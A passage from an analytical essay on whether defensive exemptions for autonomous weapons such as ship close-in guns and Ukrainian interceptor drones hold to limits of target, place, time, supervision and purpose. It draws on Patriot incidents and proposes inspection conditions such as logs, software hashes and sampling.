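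### How long it stays on, and who can stop it

The closest documented case of automatic fire outlasting a threat is from Iraq in 2003, when the Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18 was in automatic mode although no missile was coming. There is no public evidence that the permission to fire automatically had an expiry time, so the crew may not have broken any limit. An inspector could compare the hours a battery spends in automatic mode with the hours it is under attack.

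A drone's battery limits how long it can fly, but that limit may not be short enough. At full speed, a LITAVR covers 40 km in about seven minutes. A Tsyklop can stay up for nearly an hour and a half, long enough for any airspace check made before launch to go out of date. The permission to launch more drones also needs an expiry time, since a battery limits only the flight it powers.

The clearest case of missing supervision is the 2003 battery that identified an F-16 as hostile, reportedly while its crew was taking cover. With drones, the operator may be present but overloaded. The P1-SUN Long attacks after an operator confirms the target, and one operator can run dozens of missions at once, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor*. An operator running 24 six-minute missions at once would have to confirm a target every 15 seconds on average.

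The order to stop also has to reach the interceptor. The pilot of a LITAVR interceptor can be thousands of kilometres away, and Russian manufacturers have begun to fit jammers to attack drones, as Euromaidan Press reports. Such a jammer is most likely to break the link when the interceptor is close to its target, which may also be when the pilot first sees that the target is the wrong aircraft. Unannounced drills with jamming could measure how often an order to stop arrives in time.

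### What the shot is for

Purpose is the hardest limit to check because the same interception can protect a town and help an offensive. Shooting down an unarmed reconnaissance drone protects the targets it could have found for artillery, but it can also hide preparations for an attack. One unit's crews shot down 2,220 drones in 2025, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU’s Alfa sets record for shooting down enemy aircraft-type UAVs*. That total combines strike and reconnaissance drones, so it doesn't show how many were on their way to attack.

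The Bryansk ambush also had a plausible defensive purpose. It stopped Russian flights in the area for a while, according to Babel's *The spokesman of the Air Force confirmed that in May Patriot shot*. But if that makes the ambush defensive, the term could cover shooting down any aircraft that might take part in a later attack. The radar aircraft that a Patriot shot down in January 2024 is a more doubtful case, because such aircraft help others fight but drop no bombs.

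Attack drones can also carry defensive weapons. Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia has developed a Geran-2 with both an anti-aircraft missile and an explosive warhead, according to Kyiv Post's *New Russian Shahed Drone Can Target Air and Ground at Once*. If the missile protects the drone from aircraft hunting it, it is defensive in a narrow sense, but it also helps an attack succeed. The loose American clause for uncrewed vehicles might cover a supervised version of this weapon.

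A checkable rule would depend on whether the target was heading for the protected site when the weapon fired, regardless of motives. Track data can usually show this. Some feints and late turns would fall outside the rule, and a person would have to approve those shots.

### Whether containment holds

The best argument that the exemption stays within its limits is the record of automatic defences, which have been in service for more than forty years. They are designed to target machines with distinctive movements, and many of the weapons stay close to what they protect. There is no clear public case of a state attacking with an automatic mode it had approved for defence.

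Autonomous attack weapons did appear during those decades. According to Just Security, the Israeli Harpy drone could find and attack enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s. Nothing suggests that it grew out of an exemption for defensive systems. States can develop autonomous attack weapons directly, so the exemption is less likely to be the main route to them.

But the record of the older systems doesn't automatically apply to drones. A gun bolted to a ship can't search for vehicles 40 km away, whatever its software. The claim that targets are distinctive also holds much better for ballistic missiles than for drones or cruise missiles, as the mistaken shootdowns of friendly jets and airliners show.

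As critics point out, cheap interceptors lack the physical limits of a ship's gun, and they lack organisational limits too. The pilot in Ukrainska Pravda's account of off-duty Shahed hunters says the interceptor is "essentially" a regular FPV drone, and his crew's official job includes striking Russian infantry and equipment. The same crew uses the same van and many of the same skills for interception and for these strikes.

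Turning an interceptor into an attack weapon can take more than one software change. According to the Ukrainian outlet Aeronaut, The Fourth Law's first strike module couldn't handle airborne targets, and the company's founder said that adding them was possible but would need funding. This suggests that recognising a new class of target can take real development work. Once a company has software for both interception and attack, switching between them may be quick. Lock-on software that follows anything the pilot marks may not need changing.

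Upgrades can make a drone more autonomous after it has passed inspection as a piloted weapon. The LITAVR's maker, for example, gives older drones a free hardware and software upgrade that adds automatic terminal guidance. SkyFall, which makes the P1-SUN and several strike drones, is working on drones that detect, identify and engage targets independently, according to NV's *New Ukrainian JetKiller drone can intercept targets at altitudes of 9 kilometers*.

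Air defenses can support an offensive. In October 1973, Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal under the cover of missile batteries that kept Israeli aircraft at a distance. Batteries can provide this cover whether they fire automatically or a person approves each shot. So although their offensive use is a good reason to distrust the word "defensive", it is a weak reason to require approval for a shot at a missile that is about to hit a ship.

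Public evidence suggests that the exemption could plausibly stay within its limits for fixed or short-range systems, but this is unproven for mobile drones. In most documented cases where weapons crossed those limits, people chose the targets. Drones could start choosing targets themselves without looking any different.

### What an outsider can verify

Satellite images and photographs can show where a launcher stands, what sensors it has and what munition it carries, but not its firing mode, its target criteria or how long the operator has to stop a shot. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, an American drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. In 2023, its maker's chief executive said that an operator still had to approve each attack, but the drone would look the same if that policy changed.

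Even the use of a weapon can stay hidden for months. In May 2023, Ukrainian air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat blamed Russian friendly fire for the losses over Bryansk and dismissed the idea that Ukraine had used donated missile systems on Russian soil, according to *A black day for Russia's air force. Day 446 of the war* (2023), from the Polish research institute OSW. In July, a video showed a Patriot with five aircraft and the date of the ambush painted on its side. Ihnat confirmed the Patriot's role in November, according to The War Zone's *Aircraft Downed Inside Russia By Patriot System*. Outsiders needed six months to confirm which weapon was used, so they have little chance of discovering its firing mode without access to records.

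Inspectors can use logs to check when automatic mode was on, which criteria applied, who was supervising and whether anyone tried to stop a shot. They need code and tests to find out what the system would do in situations that haven't occurred. They also need access to the software that assigns targets to the drones, because they could otherwise approve every drone without examining that software.

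Governments have good reasons to resist such checks. An enemy could learn from the code which speeds and shapes the system ignores, and from recent logs where batteries stand and how many interceptors remain. Companies want to protect their designs. Records can also expose mistakes that a government would rather not be blamed for. Ihnat has defended secrecy about another Patriot interception by calling information a weapon.

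The number of interceptors also makes checking difficult. More than 20 Ukrainian companies make them, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, and one company, SkyFall, says it could make up to 50,000 a month. If an inspector examined 300 randomly chosen drones from a month's output of 50,000 and all complied, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the output broke the rules, but that could still be almost 500 drones.

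Inspectors can detect changes made to software after testing with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the software. Altering the software changes the hash. The state doesn't have to publish the software. A matching hash proves only that the software is the version the inspectors tested, so the original tests still have to be good. Inspectors should also read the drone's memory directly, because altered software could report the old hash.

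The most realistic inspector is probably someone from the same government but outside the weapons programme. Countries that pay for weapons could also ask for records. Germany, for example, has funded interceptors for Ukraine and could make access to logs a condition of future deliveries.

### A ship's gun and an interceptor drone

The first system in this assessment is a Phalanx on a ship far from air routes. The second is an interceptor drone with the LITAVR's range and the software that Ukraine tested in Kharkiv region. In that test an operator selected the target, so the drone would probably count as semi-autonomous under the American directive and need no defensive exemption. The assessment assumes that an update lets the drone select targets itself.

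| Limit | Ship's close-in gun | Autonomous interceptor drone |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Partly met: it checks speed and path, but can mistake a friendly jet for a missile | Unproven: depends on software that the maker can change |
| Place | Met: it fires within about two miles of the ship | Not met: it can fly 40 to 80 km unless something limits its range |
| Time | Met if the captain sets an expiry time | Partly met: the battery ends each flight, but not the permission to launch |
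| Supervision | Barely met: about 16 seconds from radar lock-on | Unproven: there may be minutes to intervene, but the link can fail |
| Purpose | Met in missile defence: the target must be on course to hit the ship | Unproven: it could chase a drone that is leaving or only observing |

The gun could reasonably qualify for the exemption if the captain keeps friendly aircraft out of the sector and excludes boats from automatic mode. This type of drone should not qualify in general, but a particular deployment might, such as 20 drones within 10 km of one power station, running software that inspectors have tested.

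The exemption is also less necessary for the drone than for the gun, because the drone's crew usually has time to approve each target. If a raid is too large for that, operators could approve groups of tracks before anyone allows the software to choose targets itself.

An exemption would be testable under these conditions:

- It lists the uncrewed weapons that the system may engage automatically, and testers try the software on crewed aircraft, vehicles and people as well.
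- It names the protected site and sets maximum distances from it to the launcher and to any interception. Hardware should enforce the distances where possible.
- Automatic permission expires after a fixed number of minutes, and the log records every renewal and the reason for it.
- A trained operator is at the controls and has a minimum number of seconds to stop a shot. Drills have to show that this works when links are jammed.
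- The system fires automatically only at objects on course for the protected site.
- Any change to the software, sensors, warhead or range suspends the exemption until inspectors have repeated the relevant tests.
- The system keeps tamper-evident logs, and an inspector outside the programme can read them. If the logs for an engagement are missing, the exemption lapses until someone explains why.
- The government publishes, after a delay if necessary, how many automatic engagements took place, how many were mistaken and how many an operator stopped.
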